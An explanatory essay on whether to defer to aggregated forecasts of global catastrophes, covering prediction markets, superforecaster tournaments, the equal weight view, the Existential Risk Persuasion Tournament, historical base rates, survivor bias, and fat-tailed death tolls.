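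Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) found that heavier trading made markets more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but found no significant relationship among shorter ones. Questions about public risks can also attract very little interest. Weekly COVID-19 markets on the exchange Kalshi averaged only $8,000 in trades. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000, and they did.

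### The Good Judgment Project's tournaments

Another way to get a better aggregate is to find out who forecasts well and ask only them. The main evidence for this comes from four tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. According to *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), creating IARPA was part of the intelligence agencies' response to having wrongly stated in 2002, with high confidence, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Forecasters in the tournaments got 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date.

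Five university teams entered. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led one of them, the Good Judgment Project, which began with 2,246 volunteers, all graduates. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project assigned people at random to different ways of working. In the first year, people who could see the distribution of others' forecasts were more accurate than people who worked alone, and those who worked in teams were more accurate still.

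After that year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters, about the top 2%, in five teams of twelve. If these "superforecasters" had mostly been lucky, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average. The table shows some of the second year's Brier scores, grouped by when people made their forecasts. This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions earns 0.5.

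| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last. They also had exceptional teammates, so their scores don't measure individual skill alone. But luck can't explain much of the result. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, when only about 2% would have done so by luck alone.

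The project's combined forecasts did better still. According to Tetlock's figures, collected by Kokotajlo, they beat the combined forecast of IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then stopped funding the other universities' teams, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. Teams of superforecasters beat the project's own prediction markets by 15% to 30%, which suggests that a reader who can consult both should favour the teams. Tetlock also said that the project beat a market of professional analysts inside the intelligence agencies by 25% to 30%, even though the analysts could use classified information. For someone whose only sources are newspapers, this may be the strongest reason to prefer the aggregated forecast to their own.

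The typical newspaper reader has little in common with the people who forecast well. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) found that the best forecasters were better at spotting patterns, knew more about world politics and were more open-minded than the rest. They also treated forecasting as a skill that needed practice and constant attention to current affairs. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts.

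The project's statisticians also improved on the individual forecasts. They gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, averaged the log odds, and then usually moved the result further from 50%. They reasoned that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence, so the group has grounds to be more confident than its average member. This method beat a simple average by as much as 60%. For rare events, though, the last step has a large effect. If the average is 1%, multiplying its log odds by 1.5 lowers it to 0.1%. An expert whom Kokotajlo interviewed thought, based on later data, that the success of this step had been a fluke.

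The tournaments showed that some people are consistently good at forecasting politics a few months ahead. They did not test forecasts of rare catastrophes. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that IARPA had picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

### One vote among many

Even a reader who is as good as the forecasters has a reason to defer to them. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that your own conviction should count for no more than that of any one epistemic peer, meaning someone as likely as you to be right about the question. Lewis was then working on catastrophic biological risks.

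In Lewis's main example, Adam and Beatrice are peers who have discussed all the evidence about whether a tree is an oak. Adam still thinks the chance is 80% and Beatrice thinks it is 40%. Oliver has not seen the tree, but he knows that they are equally reliable, so his best estimate is 60%. Adam knows this too, so he should also say 60%. He may not understand why the shape of the leaves doesn't convince Beatrice, but she is just as puzzled by him, and they are equally likely to be missing something. If he went a little higher because of the leaves, he would be counting them twice, since his 80% already takes them into account.

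Philosophers call this the equal weight view, or conciliationism. In a well-known example David Christensen gave in 2007, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out everyone's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Most people feel that both should become much less confident, and that neither should assume the other made the mistake. The economist Robert Aumann proved a related theorem in 1976. If two people start with the same prior probabilities, update them correctly, and have common knowledge of each other's resulting estimates, those estimates must be equal.

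Neither argument shows that people should always split the difference. Lewis repeats a counterexample in which two tossed coins both land heads. You see one coin, another person sees the other, and you each put the chance of two heads at 50%. Once you hear each other's answers, you can both conclude that the chance is 100%, because anyone who had seen a tail would have said zero. Lewis treats averaging as an approximation that works when people cannot tell who has which evidence.

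If someone estimating the risk of nuclear war gives their own view the same weight as each other forecaster's, it will have very little effect on the combined estimate. Suppose 41 forecasters have a combined estimate of 1%, calculated by averaging their log odds. If a reader who thinks the chance is 10% joins them as an equal, the combined estimate rises to 1.06%.

Experts may be biased. Nuclear specialists, for example, may overrate a danger to which they have devoted their careers. Lewis answers this objection by asking, "How are you better?" The reader would have to show that they are less biased than the specialists, and by enough to make up for knowing less. Even then, another group may be better still, such as superforecasters, who have no career in nuclear policy to protect. A reader who thinks the experts have missed something can publish it and see whether they change their minds.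 Until then, the reader should estimate what figure the experts would give after considering it, and adopt that figure.

Lewis wants people to keep thinking for themselves, because otherwise nobody would discover anything. He suggests keeping two numbers, one for how things look to you and one for what you believe after considering everyone else's views. In *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, criticizes using the crowd-error equation to support modesty, but the example of Adam and Beatrice does not depend on that equation.

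### Choosing whom to defer to

People who defer still have to use their own judgement to decide whose forecast to adopt, and that choice can matter a lot. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Someone who doesn't trust their own estimate of these risks may wonder why they should trust their choice between the two groups.

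Lewis accepts that nobody can defer without relying on some judgement of their own, and compares this to using a scientific instrument. You need your eyes to read a thermometer, but reading it is still more accurate than judging the temperature by touch. Similarly, it is easier to check who has forecast well in the past than to work out the chance of a war. A reader who can't decide between two groups can average their forecasts. In the XPT, averaging the log odds gives about 14% for catastrophe and 2.5% for extinction. Both figures are within a factor of about 2.5 of each group's answer, which is a small gap compared with the errors people make on their own.

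This works less well when it is unclear which field a question belongs to. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s who wants to know whether a vastly more powerful explosive is possible. Most experts on explosives would have said no, and the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. Lewis suggests looking for people who had heard both sides, such as the American and German governments, which took the physicists seriously. But Lewis admits that this comes close to judging the question itself. Lewis also describes catastrophic biological risk as a field so new that there may be hardly any experts to consult, so the advice is hardest to follow for some of the risks where people most want help.

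Most philosophers who study disagreement reject a view as strong as Lewis's, and a consistently modest person would seem to have to defer to them. Lewis responds by being modest about everything except modesty itself, and calls this inelegant. The exception is awkward for the general theory, but probably not a serious problem for a reader who only wants a better estimate of the risk of nuclear war.

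### What the crowd needs

The case for deference is strongest when the forecasters' errors are independent. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, favour using markets and tournaments for such risks, but they report that groups tend to do worse when their members think alike, and that blindly following others usually ends badly when most people do it. Forecasters can still work together, however. The Good Judgment Project's teams shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning, and on average they were 23% more accurate than individuals. Discussion probably made their errors more alike, but the benefit of learning from each other outweighed this.

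Aggregation also works only if some of the forecasters know something relevant. In Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather says some bets on global temperatures are reasonably close to experts' estimates. Traders can look up temperature data before they bet, and Polymarket and Kalshi gave chances of 34% and 32% that 2026 would be the hottest year on record. The epidemiologist Bill Hanage suggests that bets on pandemics may instead reflect public anxiety. For nuclear war, a few officials who neither trade nor publish forecasts may hold much of the relevant information.

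Finally, forecasters need a reason to say what they really think, though it does not have to be money. The Good Judgment Project paid its volunteers the same amount however accurate they were, and relied on public rankings to motivate them. But forecasters can only be ranked once outcomes are known, and someone who gives a probability for 2100 will probably never see how it turned out. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* warns that organisers may also be tempted to use forecasts as propaganda, by asking leading questions or choosing forecasters who already agree with them. Averaging would not remove the resulting error, because everyone on the panel would share it.

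## The case for keeping one's own estimate

Michael Dickens, who writes about charity and global risks, wrote in July 2025 that for most questions about the future he looks up the forecast on Metaculus or Manifold and more or less believes it. He wanted to do the same for existential risks, which threaten human extinction or some equally permanent disaster, because he knew very little about synthetic biology or nuclear winter. But none of the aggregated forecasts looked reliable to him, and he trusted his own estimates more.

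Scott Alexander, who argues for trusting market prices over one's own opinion, also deferred only partly to the forecasts from the XPT. He had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, and after seeing the XPT's far lower forecasts, he lowered it only to between 20% and 25%.

### Forecasts that do not fit together

Dickens found that the published figures disagreed too much to be useful. One Metaculus question gave a 0.3% chance of human extinction before 2100. A set of related questions, the Ragnarök series, implied about a 12% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 95% by then. The same series implied about 3.7% when Dickens used Metaculus' own weighted forecasts instead of the community's.

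The extinction figure can be reconciled with the other two. A fall of 95% would leave about 400 million people alive, so 0.3% and 12% could both be right if one in 40 such disasters ended in extinction. The gap between 12% and 3.7% is harder to justify, because both figures are for the same event and differ only in how Metaculus combined the answers. Someone who wants to defer to Metaculus would still have to choose between them.

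The 12% comes from multiplying the chance of each kind of catastrophe by the chance that it would then kill nearly everyone, and adding up the results. Nobody forecast it directly. Readers discussing *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, which covers the series, objected that different people had answered each question. They also pointed out that the separate risks can overlap, since a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 would not rule out an engineered pandemic in 2060. The overlap matters little when the total is 12%, but the inputs are unstable. Tamay, in *Ragnarök Question Series*, asked whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the population by 95% or more. The median answer was 68% when 226 people had forecast. Metaculus later showed 45% from 241 people, and 22% by August 2025. If nothing else had changed, AI's contribution to the total would have fallen by two-thirds.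 The matching question about natural pandemics had only 16 forecasters in Metaculus' copy.

Expert surveys have similar problems. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI to match humans at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of human labour it was 2116. The researchers also estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. They gave a higher probability when asked about this happening because people could not control advanced AI systems, although that is only one way it could happen. People judging the Irish weather made the same kind of mistake when they rated "cloudy and cold" as more likely than "cold". Combining many people's answers evidently does not always remove this mistake.

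### Who gains by correcting a mistake

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a more general reason to distrust some aggregates. He argues that a collective judgement deserves trust when people who know better can profit by correcting it. His best example, in the chapter *Inadequacy and Modesty*, is the short-term price of a heavily traded share relative to other shares. Trading firms hire talented people, pay them for beating the market, and quickly find out whether they have succeeded. Anyone who finds a systematic error of 1% could make a billion dollars, and their trades would correct the price. He therefore accepts such prices even when they seem wrong to him.

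Yudkowsky contrasts this with the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money in the years before 2013. Nobody outside the bank could change its policy, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew faster. Yudkowsky could not profit from his opinion either, because investors already expected the policy to hurt Japanese companies, and share prices reflected this. A costly mistake could therefore last for years, even after well-known economists had pointed it out.

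An estimate can be wrong even when nobody can make money by betting against it. House prices in a city may be too high, for example, but a person who knows this usually has no way to bet against them. So the argument that anyone who knows better than the market should be rich holds only where people can bet and collect their winnings.

A question about human extinction by 2100 fails this test. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar if humans go extinct by then costs one cent. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% has no reason to buy it, because nobody would be left to collect. Another who thinks the chance is practically zero could sell it, but would have to set aside 99 cents until 2100 to earn one cent.

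Metaculus uses points instead of money, but points don't reward honest forecasts of human extinction either. The Brier score normally rewards honesty, but forecasters will see their scores only if humans survive, and in that case an answer of 0% scores best, whatever they believe. Dickens quotes a forecaster who says people have joked about answering low for this reason. The same forecaster thinks a single comment he wrote may have changed the community's estimate by about 10%.

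The test has a different result for a nuclear detonation before the end of the year. Most traders would probably survive it and could collect their winnings within months, so someone with a better estimate would have a reason to trade. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives a reader more reason to ignore a crowd's figure for extinction this century than its figure for nuclear use this year.

Forecasters can have incentives other than money, but the public rankings that motivated the Good Judgment Project's volunteers also depended on questions that resolved quickly.

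### Whether Yudkowsky did know better

Even where nobody has an incentive to correct a mistake, there may be no mistake, or an outsider may be unable to find it. Yudkowsky's main evidence that outsiders can sometimes find mistakes comes from Japan. In 2013 the Bank of Japan began creating much more money. According to Yudkowsky, the economy had been shrinking and then grew by 2.3%.

In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett (2023) checked Yudkowsky's claim about Japan's economy against official data. The economy had not been shrinking before 2013, except during the financial crisis. It grew by about 2% in 2013, but Barnett could see no clear change in the trend. Inflation also did not stay near the bank's 2% target until at least 2022. Barnett does not claim that the new policy was a mistake. A defender of Yudkowsky could say that the bank never created enough inflation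 to test his view properly, but if so, Japan is not evidence that Yudkowsky knew better than the bank.

Yudkowsky's other main example is more convincing, though it is only one case. His wife had severe winter depression, and the small lamps that doctors recommend had not helped. He found no published study of much brighter light, so he spent about $600 putting up 130 LED bulbs at home. Her symptoms mostly went away in the first winter and partly in the second. The experiment was cheap, and the couple could see within months whether it was working. Someone who thinks forecasters have underestimated the risk of nuclear war cannot test that belief in the same way.

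Yudkowsky does not recommend ignoring the crowd in every case. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, he describes people who failed after taking on problems without checking whether they had a chance to do better. He also admits to backing a mistaken theory of obesity and to losing a bet with a friend who expected faster AI progress than he did.

### What McCluskey saw in the XPT

A person who has studied how a catastrophe might happen may know something that the aggregated forecast does not yet reflect. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the XPT, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the specialists he met, and that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. However, he met only a small fraction of the 169 participants, because the organisers had divided them up.

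McCluskey found that many superforecasters dismissed recent AI progress as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. His main success was with someone who couldn't see how an AI could ever understand causality. He pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about cause and effect, and they accepted that the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that they had other doubts that never came up. The organisers encouraged people to spread their attention across many of the tournament's 59 questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

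The scoring may also have kept specialised knowledge out of the forecasts. The organisers used standard scoring for questions that would resolve by 2030, but on longer-range questions they rewarded participants for matching the median forecast of people they had not talked to. A specialist who had good but hard-to-explain reasons for putting a risk at 10%, and who expected the others' median to be 1%, would score best by answering 1%. McCluskey notes that the rewards were small enough for people to ignore, and he could not tell whether they helped or hurt accuracy.

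One of the shorter-range questions, about the cost of computing for the largest AI experiment, gives some support to his view. For 2030, participants sceptical about AI risk forecast $100 million and those worried about it forecast $156 million, while McCluskey's own median was $12 billion. The specialists lowered their forecast from $10 billion to $180 million during the discussions. By 2023, McCluskey had seen an estimate of up to $150 million for a single forthcoming model. If that was about right, costs had passed the sceptics' figure seven years early, and the specialists had probably moved in the wrong direction.

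This is only one question, and someone can be right about how much companies will spend on AI without being right about whether AI will kill everyone. Despite their knowledge, the specialists were only about as accurate overall as the superforecasters on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

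McCluskey's account also gives a reason to be cautious about individual estimates, because one new idea increased his 200-fold. He had put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes other than human activity at 0.01%. Then another participant suggested that an alien invasion would count, and the organisers agreed. McCluskey thought that aliens might be watching the Earth and might become nervous about humans colonising other star systems, so he raised his estimate to 2%. Few of the other participants took the idea seriously, so it would hardly have affected their median.

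### A base rate from public records

A careful person can also estimate a risk without any inside knowledge. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, did this in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*. He wrote a program to collect Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and cases of forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world's population at the time. He found 17 events that had killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade: eight famines, five epidemics and four wars.

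Eleven events since 1500 have each killed at least 1% of the world's population, which is about 2% a year. The largest, the Second World War, killed 3.1%, so Steinhardt had to estimate the rate of disasters that kill 10% by extrapolating from smaller ones. Among the eleven, frequency seemed to fall in proportion to the death rate, so a disaster ten times as deadly would be a tenth as common. That gives 0.2% a year for a disaster that kills 10% of humanity, or about 5% over 25 years.

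There are reasons to be cautious about the 0.2%. The same pattern would predict one event every five years that killed 0.1% of humanity, but the records show fewer than one a decade, perhaps because historians missed many of the smaller ones. The pattern could also fail for very large disasters. Only two events on the list killed more than 10% of humanity, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death, in about 2,250 years, or 0.09% a year, a little under half of Steinhardt's figure. But Laplace's rule gives 0.19% for a period of about 520 years without such an event. These methods use overlapping records, so they are not independent checks, but a factor of two is small for this subject.

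A rate of 0.2% a year comes to about 14% over the 78 years from the XPT to 2100. The XPT's superforecasters gave 9% for a catastrophe by 2100 and its experts gave 20%, so one person's estimate from public lists falls between the two. This may be partly because many participants also started from historical disasters, but it still suggests that an individual who works from base rates need not be far from a panel's estimate.

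The historical record is a much weaker guide to new dangers. Steinhardt points out that no technology has yet caused a disaster on this scale by itself, so being new does not make a technology likely to cause one. But AI shares some features with things that have killed many people. Like a disease, it can copy itself and adapt, and like an army, it might act in a coordinated way. He therefore adds 10 percentage points for AI over the next 25 years, which brings his total to 15%. Two-thirds of this total comes from his own judgement about AI, and a reader who accepts his data but not that judgement would estimate 5%.

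### Why a poor aggregate is not enough

The usual objection to people who keep their own estimate is that everyone thinks they are the exception. *Inadequacy and Modesty* quotes the head of a charity on an experiment in which people guessed how well they had done on a test. Those in the bottom half thought they had beaten about 60% of the others, and those in the top half about 70%, so feeling competent is only weak evidence of being competent.

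Yudkowsky replies, elsewhere in the book, that this objection would also prove things that are obviously false. People who are dreaming usually think they are awake, and people spend about a third of their lives asleep. If your only evidence were that you think you are awake, you would have to conclude there was about a one-in-three chance that you were asleep. But you can also use the details of what you are experiencing. In the same way, Yudkowsky thinks people should judge their own reliability from everything they know about how they reason, not only from their confidence.

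He is right that people can have good evidence of their own reliability. A superforecaster, for example, has scores on hundreds of questions. But almost nobody has a record of forecasting rare catastrophes, so this reply does not help most readers much. McCluskey is only partly persuaded by *Inadequate Equilibria*. In his review he agrees that deferring too readily does harm in some areas, but not that it does so in general. He also prefers Philip Tetlock's advice to look for comparable past cases even when an event seems unique, and to balance them against theories about the event.

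Dickens put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 50% from AI, 1% from an engineered pandemic and 0.3% from nuclear war, and called these estimates poorly thought out. The figures for pandemics and nuclear war are especially hard to defend as an improvement on the aggregates, because he knew so little about such risks that he had wanted to defer on them. His complaints about long-range forecasts, such as the lack of feedback, also apply to his own numbers.

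An aggregate can be badly wrong and still be better than the reader's estimate. Suppose forecasters' combined figure for some catastrophe is ten times too low. On a scale of powers of ten, its squared error is 1. A reader whose estimates are unbiased but typically wrong by a factor of 30 has an average squared error of about 2.2. This reader would do better to adopt the forecasters' figure, even knowing that it was probably wrong, unless they also knew the direction and rough size of its error.

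People who reject an aggregate often defer to someone else. Dickens felt better about the estimates of the philosopher Toby Ord than about any platform or survey. Yudkowsky got his view of the Bank of Japan from economics bloggers, particularly Scott Sumner. McCluskey thought the XPT was weaker evidence than the growing concern of leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. All three relied on their ability to pick the right experts. That may be easier than estimating the risk itself, but they had no record of doing it well for catastrophes.

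## The case that no probability for such events can be trusted

Dickens and McCluskey distrusted particular forecasts of catastrophe, but both still settled on numbers of their own. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor advise governments not to rely on any number for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They think that people would want to see evidence if the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, but have stopped asking for it when the subject is AI.

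### What could justify a number

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement. Car insurers have past cases, and although their estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which accidents they count, that is accurate enough for their business. People have suggested comparing extinction by AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

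For asteroids, a theory can make up for missing cases. No human has seen an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have recorded thousands of small ones and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones from them. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will manage it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates don't address whether people could control it.

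That leaves judgement as the basis for an estimate, and good judges disagree. In the XPT, the AI specialists' median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons participants gave and found that they were mostly speculation of the kind anyone might offer. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI research or forecasting.

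They add that the logarithmic score pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range, because it penalises a very low forecast so severely if the event happens. This is less of a problem than it sounds. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% will score best by answering 0.505%, which is the average of the two and the right figure for a bet.

Much of the essay is about what governments owe their citizens. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, it should be able to explain why to the people who lose by the ban, and "forecasters said 3%" is not an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of AI risk as academic work, and think they may help private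 decision-makers. Someone deciding where to live or which charity to support does not have to justify the decision to the public, so the argument about what governments owe citizens does not apply, though the complaint about reliability still does.

One reader replied in the comments that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a judgement about how likely extinction is under different policies.

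### How many questions it takes to find the better forecaster

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that forecasters cannot prove their skill at estimating rare events. If forecasters could, people might reasonably trust them without an explanation. In the experiment, two forecasters, F and G, each answer a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that it says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million questions to be 95% sure of F outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score.

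The logarithmic figure is easy to check. On questions with a true probability below 1%, F's expected score is better than G's by an average of 0.0025. Only one question in a hundred has a probability that low, so the advantage across all questions is 0.000025. Scores on single questions typically vary by about 0.5, or 20,000 times the advantage. Averaging divides this variation by the square root of the number of questions, so it takes 20,000 squared, or 400 million, questions just to reduce the variation to the size of the advantage.

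But most of that variation comes from the test's design. If F and G answered the same questions, they would get identical scores on 99% of them, so luck on those questions would cancel out and only the other 1% would matter. About a thousand of these rarer questions would give F roughly a 95% chance of coming out ahead under either scoring rule.

A test made up only of rare events can also distinguish between two fixed forecasts, so it can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates such events. Suppose one forecaster gives every event a 0.1% chance and another gives each of them 1%. Each event that doesn't happen favours the lower forecast by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. If about 330 unrelated events all fail to happen, the evidence favours 0.1% by about 20 to 1.

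Such a test would still be hard to run. Even if 0.1% is right, there is a 28% chance that at least one of the 330 events will happen. One occurrence would favour the higher forecast by 10 to 1, and offsetting it would take about 250 more non-events. The test also needs more questions as the probabilities shrink. Separating 0.01% from 0.1% takes about 3,300 non-events, and separating one in ten million from one in a million takes about 3.3 million. The events must also be unrelated, because fifty questions about the same war would not count as fifty separate tests.

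The sceptics are right about single events that cannot be repeated. If humanity reaches 2100 without an AI catastrophe, its survival will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the specialists' 3% by only 1.03 to 1. Extinction would be much stronger evidence, favouring 3% by about 8 to 1, but nobody would be left to use it. A forecaster could earn trust on hundreds of other rare events, such as coups in stable countries, but the reader would have to assume that the same skill applies to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that assumption, just as they would not trust a forecast of an alien landing merely because the forecaster was good at predicting elections.

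### What eighty-one years without nuclear use prove

Nuclear war has more of a record. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. By the usual 95% standard, this rules out only risks above 3.6% a year, the level at which the chance of getting through 81 years without nuclear use falls to 5%. That chance would have been 19% at Gross's 2% a year, 44% at 1%, and 92% at 0.1%. People sometimes cite the record as evidence that deterrence works and the risk is small, but it doesn't rule out any of these three rates.

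The record does favour low estimates to some extent, because it is 4.7 times as likely if the risk is 0.1% a year as if it is 2%. But this calculation assumes that the risk has been the same every year. If it was much higher in 1962 than in 1995, the record is evidence about the average over the whole period, and the risk in 2026 could be well above or below that average.

Estimates based on close calls are also open to doubt. In a conversation quoted in *Nuclear war anthropics*, someone told the philosopher Toby Ord that they would have given many past near misses a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war. Ten such incidents would leave less than a 6% chance of having had no war. Ord replied that estimates this high may be wrong, and that it is extremely hard to assign probabilities to past events when you know how they turned out. *Nuclear war anthropics* also considers the possibility that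 the estimates were reasonable and people alive today have been lucky.

### The worlds without survivors

That explanation relies on survivor bias, which Tegmark and Bostrom noticed in the collider safety case. People can study only a history that someone survived, and *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes the historical record look too safe. The paper is mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions.

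Imagine 1,000 worlds in which such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening over a million years, and people have a 10% chance of surviving it. The eruption happens in about 500 worlds, and people survive it in about 50. Together with the 500 worlds that had no eruption, that leaves 550 where someone can check the geological record, and only 9% of those had an eruption. The true probability is 5.5 times that share. This factor grows with the deadliness of the eruption and has no upper limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone. They also point out that nobody could find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit the Earth in the last million years, because the impact would have killed everyone.

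In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic but argues that survival is itself evidence that the risk is low, and that this cancels the bias. Suppose geologists find one eruption in eleven million-year periods. Survivors would typically find this record if the true chance of an eruption were 50% per period, but that doesn't make 50% probable, because they would have had only a 0.14% chance of surviving all eleven periods. If the chance of an eruption were one in eleven, they would have had a 39% chance of surviving. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by about 281 to 1.

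Most survivors in the safer world would find no eruption, so once you know that people survived, finding one favours the higher figure, but only by 3.9 to 1. Together, the evidence favours one in eleven by about 72 to 1, exactly the ratio you would get by ignoring survivor bias and treating the eruptions like tosses of a biased coin.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth throughout its history and would have existed whatever happened here. The Martian can estimate the risk from the record in the ordinary way. A human with the same record has essentially the same evidence and so should reach the same estimate. Survivor bias does mislead people in other cases. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from finding that none has had a fatal heart attack. But if the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet and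 all had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for it.

Philosophers have not settled whether to correct for survivor bias, partly because they disagree about whether a person's own existence is evidence about how many people there are. Thomas expects this to be one of the controversial points. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also argues against the correction, though its author was extremely uncertain. If these critics are right, people can use the record of natural disasters without adjusting it, and Tegmark and Bostrom did not need to correct the collider safety argument.

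The dispute has little effect on estimates of nuclear war, because most such wars would leave survivors. If one nuclear war in ten would have left nobody to study the record, the record would understate the risk by a factor of at most 1.11 under Ćirković and colleagues' formula. The short length of the record, 81 years, is a bigger problem.

### The size of the loss

Even with an accurate probability, a reader may not know how much to worry. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, has argued for years that forecasting tournaments ask the wrong kind of question. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who tells the boss that the market will probably go up but has bet on a fall. The bet makes sense if the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, because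 it will probably rise but its average change is a fall of 2.3%.

A forecast of catastrophe usually gives the probability that deaths will exceed some threshold K. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, show what this leaves out. If X is the number of deaths, the expected deaths from events above the threshold are

K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K upwards.

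The first term treats every catastrophe as if it killed exactly K people, and the second adds the deaths beyond K. For a quantity such as human height, the second term hardly matters, because people taller than 2.2 metres are on average only slightly taller than that. Death tolls from wars and pandemics have fat tails, meaning that above a certain size, the chance of exceeding x deaths falls only in proportion to x^−α, where α is the tail index. The smaller α is, the more of the expected harm comes from the largest events.

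The next table shows how much this can matter. In each row, the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people is 1%, and deaths cannot exceed 8 billion.

| Tail index α | Average deaths in such a catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 million | 200,000 |
| 1 | 77 million | 770,000 |
| 0.5 | 560 million | 5.6 million |

A forecaster could be exactly right about the 1% probability and still leave the expected harm uncertain by a factor of 28. Taleb and colleagues put α well below 1 for both pandemics and wars. They also show that small errors in a probability can produce very large errors in the estimated size of a disaster. If a planner's probabilities are wrong by a factor of ten, the estimated size of a disaster with a 1% chance of happening will be wrong by a factor of about 3 when α is 2 and 100 when α is 0.5. Taleb and colleagues would therefore prepare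 for pandemics by studying the whole range of possible death tolls rather than asking champion forecasters for a single number. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) had made a similar case about COVID-19.

Philip Tetlock co-led the Good Judgment Project. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, he and two colleagues reply that the project was designed to help intelligence analysts with questions that would resolve soon, not to estimate extreme losses (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022). They see that purpose as complementary to Taleb's work. A government that wants to catch most real threats has to accept some false alarms, and better forecasters let it accept fewer. In their rough illustration, a government that wanted to catch 84% of real threats would get false alarms in 50% of harmless cases with superforecasters and 67% with ordinary forecasters.

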